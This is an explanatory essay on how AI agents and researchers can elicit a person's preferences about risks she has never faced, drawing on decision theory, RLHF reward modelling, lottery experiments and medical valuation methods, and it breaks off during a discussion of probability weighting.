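# Eliciting a person's preferences about risky choices they have not experienced

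## What it means to ask about a risk someone has never faced

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them or watching what they choose. Economists use bets, doctors use descriptions of treatments, and AI researchers use pairs of model outputs. It is harder when the person has never taken the risk in question, because there are no earlier choices to consult and the person may not know what they want either. This is a practical problem for AI agents. An agent that books, buys and signs for its principal (the person it acts for) will encounter such risks and have to decide how to handle them.

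A woman has had back pain for eleven years and lets an AI agent run her calendar and correspondence. While she is on a plane, a hospital offers her a slot for spinal surgery that another patient has cancelled, and it wants an answer within the hour. The surgeon estimates an 80 per cent chance of lasting relief and a 20 per cent chance that the pain stays and she permanently loses the feeling in one leg. She has never had an operation or a numb leg, and she barely remembers life without the pain. She and the agent have talked about surgery once, in general terms. Should the agent accept the slot?

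### Three gaps

A patient considering surgery for pain might lack facts. For example, she might think a numb leg would leave her in a wheelchair, when nearly all of this surgeon's patients walk unaided. She might have the facts but not know how the outcome would feel. Or she might never have decided how much risk she would accept to be rid of the pain, so she couldn't find the answer by searching her memory.

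The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes people with a gap in their preference ordering that knowledge or reflection would fill in exactly one way. The preference they would then have is their informed preference. If they lack only facts, telling them the odds and outcomes lets them form it. For the woman on a plane, the agent has to estimate what she would say after hearing the odds and outcomes.

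Facts help much less when someone cannot tell what an outcome would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent with her work on transformative experience, and the standard example is becoming a parent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other people's testimony cannot tell you what the experience will be like for you, and the experience also changes what you care about, so you judge the result by somewhat different values from those you used to make the choice. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that one can still estimate the value of such an experience in advance. This matters a good deal for an agent, which needs only an estimate. It could ask people who live with a numb leg how they rate their lives, or have the woman spend a day with the leg anaesthetised. If it relies on other people's ratings, it remains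 uncertain how closely she resembles them.

A preference may also be unsettled, in which case more careful measurement cannot find it because it does not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some gaps in a person's preference ordering can be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine beforehand which one the person will reach. Other gaps cannot be filled at all. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. The woman needs time to deliberate and more than one form of the question. In the meantime, the agent does best to keep her options open, for instance by asking the hospital to hold the slot until she lands.

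"I don't know" is a natural answer in all three situations, so the agent can easily choose the wrong remedy. A brochure helps a woman who lacks facts, but if she has no settled view, she may form one as she reads it and give extra weight to whatever is on the first page.

### Utility, odds and attitudes to risk

Suppose for a moment that she has the facts, can picture the outcomes and knows her own mind. Decision theorists would treat the operation as a lottery, meaning an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and would compute its expected utility:

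$$EU(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(S_i)\,u(A\mid S_i)$$

The $S_i$ are the ways things might turn out, $p(S_i)$ is the probability of each, and $u(A\mid S_i)$ is the utility, or value, she assigns to the result of doing $A$ in that case. If she rates the numb leg at 0 and lasting relief at 100, the operation is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The agent should accept if she rates her present life at 70 and decline if she rates it at 85. The decision therefore depends on how she rates her present life, which she knows well, relative to two conditions she has never experienced.

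Even exact utilities and odds may not determine which risky option a person prefers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They agree that they have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They differ in risk attitude, which is how much average payoff a person will give up to avoid, or to obtain, a spread of possible outcomes. Expected utility does not account for this spread. A coin flip for a gain of 10 or a loss of 1 has the same expected value, 4.5, as a coin flip for a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001. Almost nobody would treat those as the same bet, even if the payoffs were measured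 in units of utility.

An older way to account for caution in expected utility theory is to assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example based on the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Suppose $499,999 is worth 10 units of utility, $1 million is worth 16, and nothing is worth 0. An even chance of $1 million or nothing is then worth 8 units, so a person who maximises expected utility takes the sure $499,999, even though the gamble pays a dollar more on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat risk attitude as separate from utility. The choice between these approaches matters for an agent because a utility curve fitted to someone's feelings about money may not describe her feelings about surgery.

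A pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows that a curved utility scale cannot fully explain how people choose between risks. In the first choice, people can have a million dollars for certain, or an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11 per cent chance of a million or a 10 per cent chance of five million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. But in both choices, taking the second option means giving up an 11 per cent chance of one million for a 10 per cent chance of five million. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same answer both times, whatever utilities someone attaches to the sums.

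People who answer as most of Allais's subjects did seem to treat the step from 99 to 100 per cent as larger than the step from 10 to 11. Psychologists call this probability weighting. It sits alongside loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss for more than a gain of equal size, in the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In its simple form the theory replaces expected utility with

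$$V=\sum_{i} w(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

where $w$ bends the probabilities and $v$ measures each outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, falling more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. Someone who counts losses double values an even chance of winning 100 or losing 60 at 50 − 60 = −10, and refuses a bet that pays 20 on average. Bent probabilities also help to explain how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance, since small chances loom large in each. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard prospect theory as the better description of how people depart from the standard model.

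Suppose the woman hears "20 per cent" and acts as if the figure were 40. She may have misjudged the number, in which case a better explanation would change her answer. Or she may have understood it and mind the bad outcome that much, in which case her reluctance is part of what she wants and the agent should respect it. Clatterbuck and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish the two using choices alone.

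### Saying, doing and what she would have said

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actual choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues generally trust actual behaviour more as evidence of risk attitudes, but there is no such behaviour to observe for a risk the person has never faced. The agent can only extrapolate from related choices, such as a woman's decisions to insure her phone and to quit a job without having another. These choices can also mislead, because an observer can easily assume that someone rejected options they never considered.

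An agent can use questions about situations that are not real in two ways. In hypothetical elicitation, it describes the operation and asks the woman what she would choose. In counterfactual elicitation, it estimates what she would have answered under conditions that did not occur, such as after a long talk with ten former patients. She actually answers the hypothetical question, well or badly, but the counterfactual estimate is a prediction that nobody can check without creating the missing conditions. This is impossible in the extreme case, where the agent estimates what she would answer if she were fully informed.

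Any of these methods can be judged on its validity (whether it measures the preference it is meant to measure) and its reliability (whether it gives the same result when repeated). If the woman turns down the operation on Monday and again on Friday, the question looks reliable, but she may be reporting a dread of hospitals that has little to do with the risk. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the ratings that AI companies collect. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent ratings, but they will measure informativeness instead of helpfulness. Validity can be tested by comparing what people said with what they later did, but for a risk they have never faced, that comparison is usually unavailable when the agent has to decide. A consistent answer can therefore seem more valid than it is.

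### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

All of this assumes that the woman has a preference to elicit. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from simple gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets of nearly equal average value. One, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The other, the dollar bet, offered a larger but less likely win, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2. In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

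If people used the same utilities to choose between bets and to price them, they would ask more for the bet they had chosen. But in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the dollar bet. They also rated their preferences as at least as strong in the pairs they reversed as in the pairs where they stayed consistent, so the reversals are hard to explain by indifference.

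Carelessness does not explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which everyone had one true preference per pair and misreported it at some rate, but no workable solution fitted the answers. The closest fit would make the two opposite kinds of reversal equally common, whereas people chose the P bet but priced the dollar bet higher in 42.5 per cent of responses, and chose the dollar bet but priced the P bet higher in 3.1 per cent. When another group named the most they would pay for each bet instead of the least they would accept, reversals were less frequent, though 46 of 66 people still tended to reverse in the predicted direction. In a third experiment, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and three rounds of each question. Six of them always reversed after choosing the P bet, and five more sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic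 later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

Their explanation is that people approach the two tasks differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Selling prices for dollar bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives the probabilities more weight. One student said his valuation of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

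Such answers can cost a person money. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but in the last round he priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. By his own answers, he would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 400, ending with no bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers explained this kind of loop to students who were slow to change their inconsistent answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so after hearing about the loop, and two insisted that their first answers showed how they really felt.

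Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when it forms while the person is answering, so that the question partly shapes it. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that would bring out the effect, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday decisions. But their students had complete information about small sums of money. The woman with back pain has far less information, and her answer probably depends at least as much on whether the agent asked her to choose the surgery or to name what she would pay for it. A constructed answer transfers badly to other contexts, but it is still useful. Ghafouri and colleagues think it carries partial information about which considerations matter to the person.

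### From answers to a reward function

AI developers mostly collect choices, and they turn them into numbers. Value learning means inferring from human evidence what an AI system should aim at, and its usual product is a reward function, a numerical score that ranks outcomes or behaviour. The most common bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers option $A$ to option $B$ as

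$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give an even split. A lead of one point means that the person picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players predicting who wins.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network $r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which for clear-cut choices means minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$,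 while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to earn a high score from $r$. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 at OpenAI. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked model outputs, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and the language model was then trained to score highly on the reward model. The researchers acknowledged that this aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

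*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions the formula makes about the person answering: their preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures those preferences, only the difference between two rewards affects the choice, and one comparison does not influence another. It adds that real answers often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different feature catches their attention in each comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that the person has a preference at all and that the task captures it. They grant that this often holds when one of two outputs is clearly better. The assumption is least safe when the situation is new to the person.

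Risk brings a further difficulty because the Bradley–Terry scale measures how consistently someone chooses, which need not match how much they care. Suppose the woman picks relief over her present life in 95 comparisons out of 100, and her present life over the numb leg in 95 out of 100. Bradley–Terry makes both steps the same size, so her present life is halfway between the extremes, at 50 on the earlier scale, where she had put it at 70. An agent that averaged these rewards would accept surgery with a 60 per cent chance of success, but she would refuse it.

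Asking her to compare gambles as well as outcomes partly solves this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the matching formula, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. The gamble's expected utility replaces the reward, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person's choices follow expected utility. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows her choices approach perfect consistency. But the formula treats every departure from expected utility as noise. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed a 10 per cent chance that a contractor answered at random. Allais's choices and the reversals between bids and choices go mostly in one direction, so a random error term will not account for them.

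A fitted reward also can't be used to distinguish the three gaps. If the woman chooses surgery half the time, the two options get equal scores, whether she values them equally, is guessing because she lacks the facts, or has no view and answers to be polite (survey researchers call this last case a non-attitude). Christiano and colleagues let their contractors reply that they could not compare two clips, but left those replies out of the data. Leaving them out probably matters little for one-second clips of a simulated robot, but the same reply from the woman on the plane would be a reason to ask the hospital for more time.

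## Lottery experiments: imagined stakes and described odds

When an agent asks the woman on the plane about spinal surgery, she can only imagine having something at stake, and she knows the odds only as percentages quoted to her. Economists and psychologists have studied both problems with sums of money. In some experiments, they ask people what they would choose if a prize were real, then offer the real prize. In others, they give one group the odds in writing and let another group learn them by trial. Lotteries are very different from surgery, but experimenters can use them to compare what people say they would choose with what they actually choose.

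### A list of ten choices

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, designed what became one of the standard tests of risk attitude, which economists call a price list. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery, A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both lotteries have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last.

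| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Value of r at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
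| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A four times and then switches to B. Most people stay with A longer, and the row where they switch indicates how much average payoff they will give up for safety. A person who switches at row 7, for example, has turned down an extra 51 cents on average in row 6.

Converting the row into a measure of risk aversion takes an assumption about the shape of utility. Holt and Laury designed the list around

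$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $x$ is the payoff and $r$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At $r=0$ utility rises in step with money. A positive $r$ makes each extra dollar count for less, which produces caution, and a negative $r$ produces a taste for gambling. (At $r=1$ the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm replaces it.)

A person with $r=0.5$ has utility equal to twice the square root of the payoff. In row 6, the expected utility of A is 0.6 × 2√2.00 + 0.4 × 2√1.60 = 2.71, and that of B is 0.6 × 2√3.85 + 0.4 × 2√0.10 = 2.61, so she chooses A. In row 7, the values are 2.74 and 2.94, so she switches to B after six safe choices.

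The experimenter sees only where the person switches from A to B, and has to infer $r$ from that. Someone with an $r$ of 0.41 is equally happy with either lottery in row 6, so anyone who still takes A there must have a higher $r$. The same is true in row 7 at 0.68, so anyone who takes B there must have a lower $r$. Six safe choices therefore put $r$ between about 0.41 and 0.68. This range is fairly wide, since someone at the bottom of it would swap an even chance of $100 or nothing for about $31, and someone at the top would accept about $11.

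Under this formula, multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies the utility of both lotteries by $20^{1-r}$. The factor cancels, so experimenters can test whether a person switches at the same row when the top prize is $3.85 and when it is $77, as someone with a constant $r$ should.

### Imagined and real money

Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 people, mostly students with some business-school staff. In the fullest version of the experiment, people first filled in the small list for cash, then a list with much larger prizes, knowing they would not be paid, and then the same large list for cash. The experimenters picked one row of each list at random and played out the lottery the person had chosen there. To enter the large cash round, people had to give up their winnings from the small one, so that feeling richer would not affect their choices, and everyone agreed. At the largest scale, 90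 times the original, lottery A paid $180 or $144 and lottery B paid $346.50 or $9.

The people who answered all three lists made these numbers of safe choices on average:

| Scale of the large list | People | Small list, cash | Large list, imagined | Large list, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

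People treated an imaginary $346.50 much as they had treated a real $3.85. They became far more careful when the large sums were real. At the largest scale, six of the 18 people refused B in every row where it might pay only $9. Of the 93 people who answered both the imaginary and the real version at 20 times the original scale, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 did not change and seven were less cautious.

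Holt and Laury concluded that people cannot imagine how they would behave when a lot is at stake, and that they typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. They were arguing against Kahneman and Tversky, who had used hypothetical questions to develop prospect theory and defended the method by supposing that people can often tell how they would act if the choice were real.

Even if imagined answers are too bold, an agent that instead extrapolates from its principal's small real risks can make large errors, as Holt and Laury's data show. A constant $r$ predicts that caution doesn't change with the size of the prizes, so it misses the increase in caution entirely. The other common formula, $u(x)=-e^{-ax}$, predicts too large an increase. With $a=0.2$, it predicts five safe choices on the list with small prizes, which is about right, but nine on the list with prizes 20 times larger,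 where people averaged six.

A hybrid of the two formulas fitted much better. Its relative risk aversion grows with the payoff as $r+a(1-r)x^{1-r}$. Holt and Laury estimated $r=0.269$ and $a=0.029$, which gives about 0.30 for a payoff of $2 and about 1.2 for a payoff of $180. But they used cash choices at all four scales, so an observer who had seen only the $2 choices could not have known how quickly risk aversion rises with the payoff.

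### What the order of the questions adds

The large cash list always came after the small one in this experiment, so people might have grown more cautious from having seen the list before. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Risk aversion and incentive effects* with 178 students at the University of South Carolina. One group answered only a list with prizes ten times the original, and another answered the original list and then the large one. All payments were real. The average $r$ was 0.37 on the small list, 0.57 for people who saw only the large list, and 0.74 for people who saw the large list second. So 0.20 of the apparent 0.37 rise came from the larger prizes and 0.17 from the order.

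In their reply, which kept the title *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury reported a new experiment at the University of Virginia in which most people saw only one list. With real money, the average rose from 5.7 safe choices on the small list to 6.7 on a list with prizes 20 times larger. With imagined money, it went from 5.6 to 5.7. The original finding therefore holds, although Harrison and colleagues were right that order matters. Their result is also a warning for anyone who designs questions for an agent, because starting with a small, easy gamble may change the answer to a later, serious one by almost as much as the stakes do.

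The Virginia figures also show that the bias appeared only when the prizes were large. On the list with small prizes, people gave nearly the same answers whether the payment was real or imagined.

### Later comparisons of real and imagined payment

Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, gave four standard risk tasks to 1,480 students, private investors and finance professionals, and paid a random half according to their choices. Paid and unpaid groups did not differ significantly in ten of twelve comparisons. Both exceptions came from Holt and Laury's list, where paid students and paid professionals were slightly more cautious than their unpaid counterparts. The top prize was €60, or €15 for students, so we cannot tell from these results how people would choose with a month's wages at risk.

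Some studies may have found no difference between real and hypothetical stakes because participants in the hypothetical condition thought they would be paid. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* reports that many participants who read standard hypothetical instructions still expected to receive the money. The confusion went away only when the instructions stated explicitly that "unfortunately, the money is not real". Hackethal and colleagues told their unpaid participants that they would not receive the payoffs, so this objection is weaker for their study than for some others.

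Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *How Real is Hypothetical?* in Nairobi, where they could afford large stakes. They gave 955 students the choices that Allais had devised, with a top prize of either 500 or 50,000 shillings. The larger sum was about $400, or four to five months' income for a typical participant. In the first choice, 56 per cent took the certain payment when the prizes were large and real, 48 per cent when they were large and imaginary, and only 15 per cent when they were small and real. In the second choice, where neither option is certain, 32 per cent took the safer option with large real prizes, 17 per cent with large imaginary prizes and 5 per cent with small real prizes.

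People again understated their caution about large sums, clearly so in the second choice. But their choices about imagined large prizes predicted their choices about real ones much better than their choices about real small prizes did. This complicates the general rule that behaviour is better evidence than talk, which Clatterbuck and colleagues favour for risk attitudes. If the Nairobi result carries over to other large risks, an agent would learn more by asking a woman directly about the operation than by watching her buy phone insurance, even though her answer would probably be somewhat too bold.

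The students in Nairobi also responded to the size of an imagined prize, unlike Holt and Laury's participants. The share who took the certain payment rose from 28 to 48 per cent when the imaginary sums grew a hundredfold. Several months' income may be easier to take seriously than $346.50, or the offer of a certain payment may make it easier to imagine ending up with nothing. At small stakes, people even claimed to be more cautious than they were. An agent therefore can't assume that hypothetical answers always overstate a person's willingness to take risks.

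Researchers also can't apply a standard correction, such as adding one safe choice to whatever a person reports, because almost half of the 93 people in Holt and Laury's comparison needed no correction. Fitzgerald (2026) points out in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that an average difference between real and imagined payment, even one of zero, doesn't show whether imagined payment distorts a comparison between groups or between two ways of presenting a choice. For example, if doctors exaggerate their willingness to take risks and students don't, a hypothetical survey will get the gap between them wrong.

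Fitzgerald reanalysed an experiment in which people chose whether to buy yogurt, either from pictures and labels or in a virtual-reality shop. Imagined payment raised the purchase rate by 18 percentage points. It changed the effect of virtual reality by less than a third of that amount, and this change could have been due to chance. Using the 18 points to correct the virtual-reality result would probably have made it less accurate.

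### Measures that disagree

Even an agent that avoids all these problems by using real money, large stakes and a single list would measure only what the woman does with that list. Holt and Laury noted that people can look risk-averse when they name a price for buying a lottery and risk-seeking when they name a price for selling it, so they asked for choices instead. Later researchers have compared far more methods, with discouraging results.

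Frey and colleagues (2017) gave the same people 39 measures of risk taking. Some were tasks such as choosing between lotteries, others asked how often people did risky things, and the rest asked how willing they were to take risks. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.20 for measures of the same kind, and between 0.03 and 0.13 for measures of different kinds. Even at 0.20, one measure accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in another, so someone who looks cautious on one test is only slightly more likely than others to look cautious on the next.

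Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six behavioural tasks in 1,507 people. The tasks gave different estimates of how cautious each person was and different rankings of who was more cautious than whom. People also used different strategies on different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggested that people may construct their risk preferences during the task, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students seemed to do when they priced bets.

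Some of this disagreement is random error. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled long-running surveys that had asked the same people about risk more than once, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. It estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often people did risky things, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Harrison and colleagues, however, had reported that attitudes measured with real payments seemed stable over several months.

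Noise limits how closely two measures can agree, even if they measure the same thing. In the usual statistical model, their correlation can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.25 for a behavioural task and 0.61 for a question about willingness to take risks, the limit is √(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.39. Frey and colleagues found correlations well below this between different kinds of measure, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement, with the rest due to the measures capturing different things.

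Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but the results varied widely between tasks.

Combining many measures helps. Frey and colleagues used a statistical model to extract a general tendency to take risks from all 39 measures, and separate factors for areas such as health, money and traffic. The general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that the model explained. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a correlation of 0.85 between general-factor scores taken six months apart, in about a hundred people. A value-learning system could use this score as a starting estimate of someone's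 risk attitude. But a woman can be cautious in general and still want this operation, which is presumably why the model needed a separate factor for health.

### Asking people how they see themselves

Paid lottery tasks have low reliability, which is awkward for economists, who have long suspected that what people say is unreliable when no money is at stake. Dohmen and colleagues (2011), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, studied about the simplest alternative, a single question in a large German household survey. It asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they generally are to take risks. The researchers also offered a separate sample of 450 adults a lottery for up to €300, with a chance of real payment, and found that answers to the question predicted lottery choices. In the survey, the answers were also correlated with decisions such as holding shares, smoking and becoming self-employed.

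Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked more than 3,000 people to explain their answers to this question. They mostly recalled their own actions and experiences, especially voluntary acts with serious consequences. Strangers who read the explanations reached similar conclusions about how willing each person was to take risks. So the question probably works because people summarise years of decisions made at higher stakes than any laboratory could offer.

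It stops being useful for an unfamiliar risk. The woman can remember quitting a job, but she has no memory of surgery to draw on. Her answer gives an agent a reasonable first guess, which the agent should be ready to revise. Questions about a specific area are not necessarily more reliable either. Bagaïni and colleagues put reliability at 0.91 for reports of smoking but only 0.18 for behaviour in the ethical domain.

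### Reading the odds and discovering them

All the lotteries so far had their probabilities written down, but people often learn about risks by trying something repeatedly or by watching what happens to others. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared reading the odds with trying the lotteries, using 100 students and six pairs of lotteries. Half of the students read the prizes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome from the lottery behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

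One pair offered 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. Among students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who sampled. The difference reversed in another pair, which offered 3 points for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 32. There, 48 per cent of readers took the gamble, but only 20 per cent of samplers did. The less likely outcome of the gamble was getting nothing in the first pair and winning 32 points in the second. In both pairs, students who read about the unlikely outcome gave it a lot of weight, as prospect theory predicts, while students who sampled behaved as if it mattered less than its probability warranted.

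Much of this follows from arithmetic. The chance of missing an event of probability $p$ in $n$ independent draws is

$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^n$$

Someone who draws ten times from a lottery with a 10 per cent event has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, chance of never seeing the event. They have a 39 per cent chance of seeing it exactly once, and only a 26 per cent chance of seeing it more often than its true rate. Small samples therefore tend to make rare events look rarer. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study typically drew about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per lottery. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event at least once, a person needs 29 draws if its probability is 10 per cent and 299 if it is 1 per cent.

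The woman might well prefer to hear from former patients than to read a percentage. If she spoke to ten, each of whom had independently faced the 20 per cent risk the surgeon quoted, there would be an 11 per cent chance that none had a numb leg and a 38 per cent chance that at most one did. She could learn much more about life after the operation but end up with a less accurate idea of the odds.

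*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 lottery choices by over 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between the choices of people who read the odds and those of people who learned about them by sampling outcomes. The size of the gap depended on the lotteries, particularly on whether one option was certain. The largest cause was that people sampled few outcomes before choosing. The gap shrank but did not vanish in studies that practically eliminated sampling error, so some people who had seen the correct frequencies still chose differently from people who had read them.

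This remainder is the hard part for value learning. Someone who never saw the rare event has a false belief about the odds, which an agent can correct by telling her the true ones. But if she saw the event at exactly the right rate and still gives it less weight than she would if the odds were described to her, neither answer rests on a factual mistake. The agent then can't tell from the two answers which one to build into a reward function.

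### Letting investors live through the returns

Financial advisers face a version of this problem when they ask clients how much risk they can stand. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, had participants divide money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Participants learned about the risky fund from written figures, from a graph, by drawing simulated returns one at a time, or from a tool that combined all three. Those who drew returns or used the combined tool put more money into the risky fund, felt more confident about it, and thought a loss was less likely.

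Taking more risk does not by itself make a decision better, but two other findings suggest that the simulation helped. People who had used the combined tool answered questions about the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately. They were also no more dissatisfied with their results and were willing to take similar risks when they chose again. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, likewise found that simulated returns led people to choose riskier products, which they understood better and did not later regret choosing. If people had avoided the risky fund because they overestimated the chance of a loss, the tool brought their choice closer to their informed preference.

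The evidence for sampling alone is weaker because the gain in accuracy came with the combined tool. Someone who draws 20 simulated years from a market with a 2 per cent annual chance of a crash will see no crash about two times in three. She may then put more into shares because she has not seen the crash that would frighten her. A designer can avoid this by matching the frequencies in the sample to the stated odds and keeping those odds on the screen. The simulation then depends on the estimated odds, which are hard to get right for events that have happened only a few times.

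Simulated losses also involve no real money. A client who stays calm as her imaginary savings fall by 40 per cent is still answering a hypothetical question, and Holt and Laury's participants understated their caution when the stakes were hypothetical. Satisfaction after a short experiment with modest payments does not rule out the same error here. An adviser, or an AI agent in the same position, could ask the client for her choice before and after the simulation and check each time whether she can state the chance of a loss. If her choice changes as her understanding of the odds improves, the later choice deserves more weight. If she understood the odds all along and her choice still changes, it is safer to start with the smaller holding, which she can increase after living through a real bad year.

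## Medical choices about illnesses the patient has not had

People cannot try out kidney failure on a small scale, the way an investor who is unsure how she would bear a loss can start with a small holding and add to it later. Health researchers have therefore spent decades asking people to value illnesses they have never had, and they can compare the answers with those of people who have the illness. They also study how someone else can work out what a patient would have chosen when she is unconscious or confused, a problem that never came up in the lottery experiments.

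### How much risk of death a cure is worth

The standard gamble puts a number on an illness by finding the largest risk of death a person would accept to be rid of it. An interviewer describes a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills the patient painlessly, and asks whether the person would take it or stay ill. Suppose a man with severe arthritis would take the treatment at a 5 per cent risk of death, would refuse it at 15 per cent, and can't decide at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, then, the two options are worth the same to him. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the value of life with his arthritis is

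$$u(\text{illness})=0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$$

Health economists multiply the value people give a state of health by the years spent in it, so ten years with arthritis valued at 0.9 count as nine years in full health. Some health services use these totals to decide which treatments to pay for, so an error in the value also affects people who were not surveyed.

The calculation assumes that a 90 per cent chance of a cure is worth exactly 90 per cent of a cure. It is worth less to someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a typical weighting curve in 1992 from choices between money gambles:

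$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

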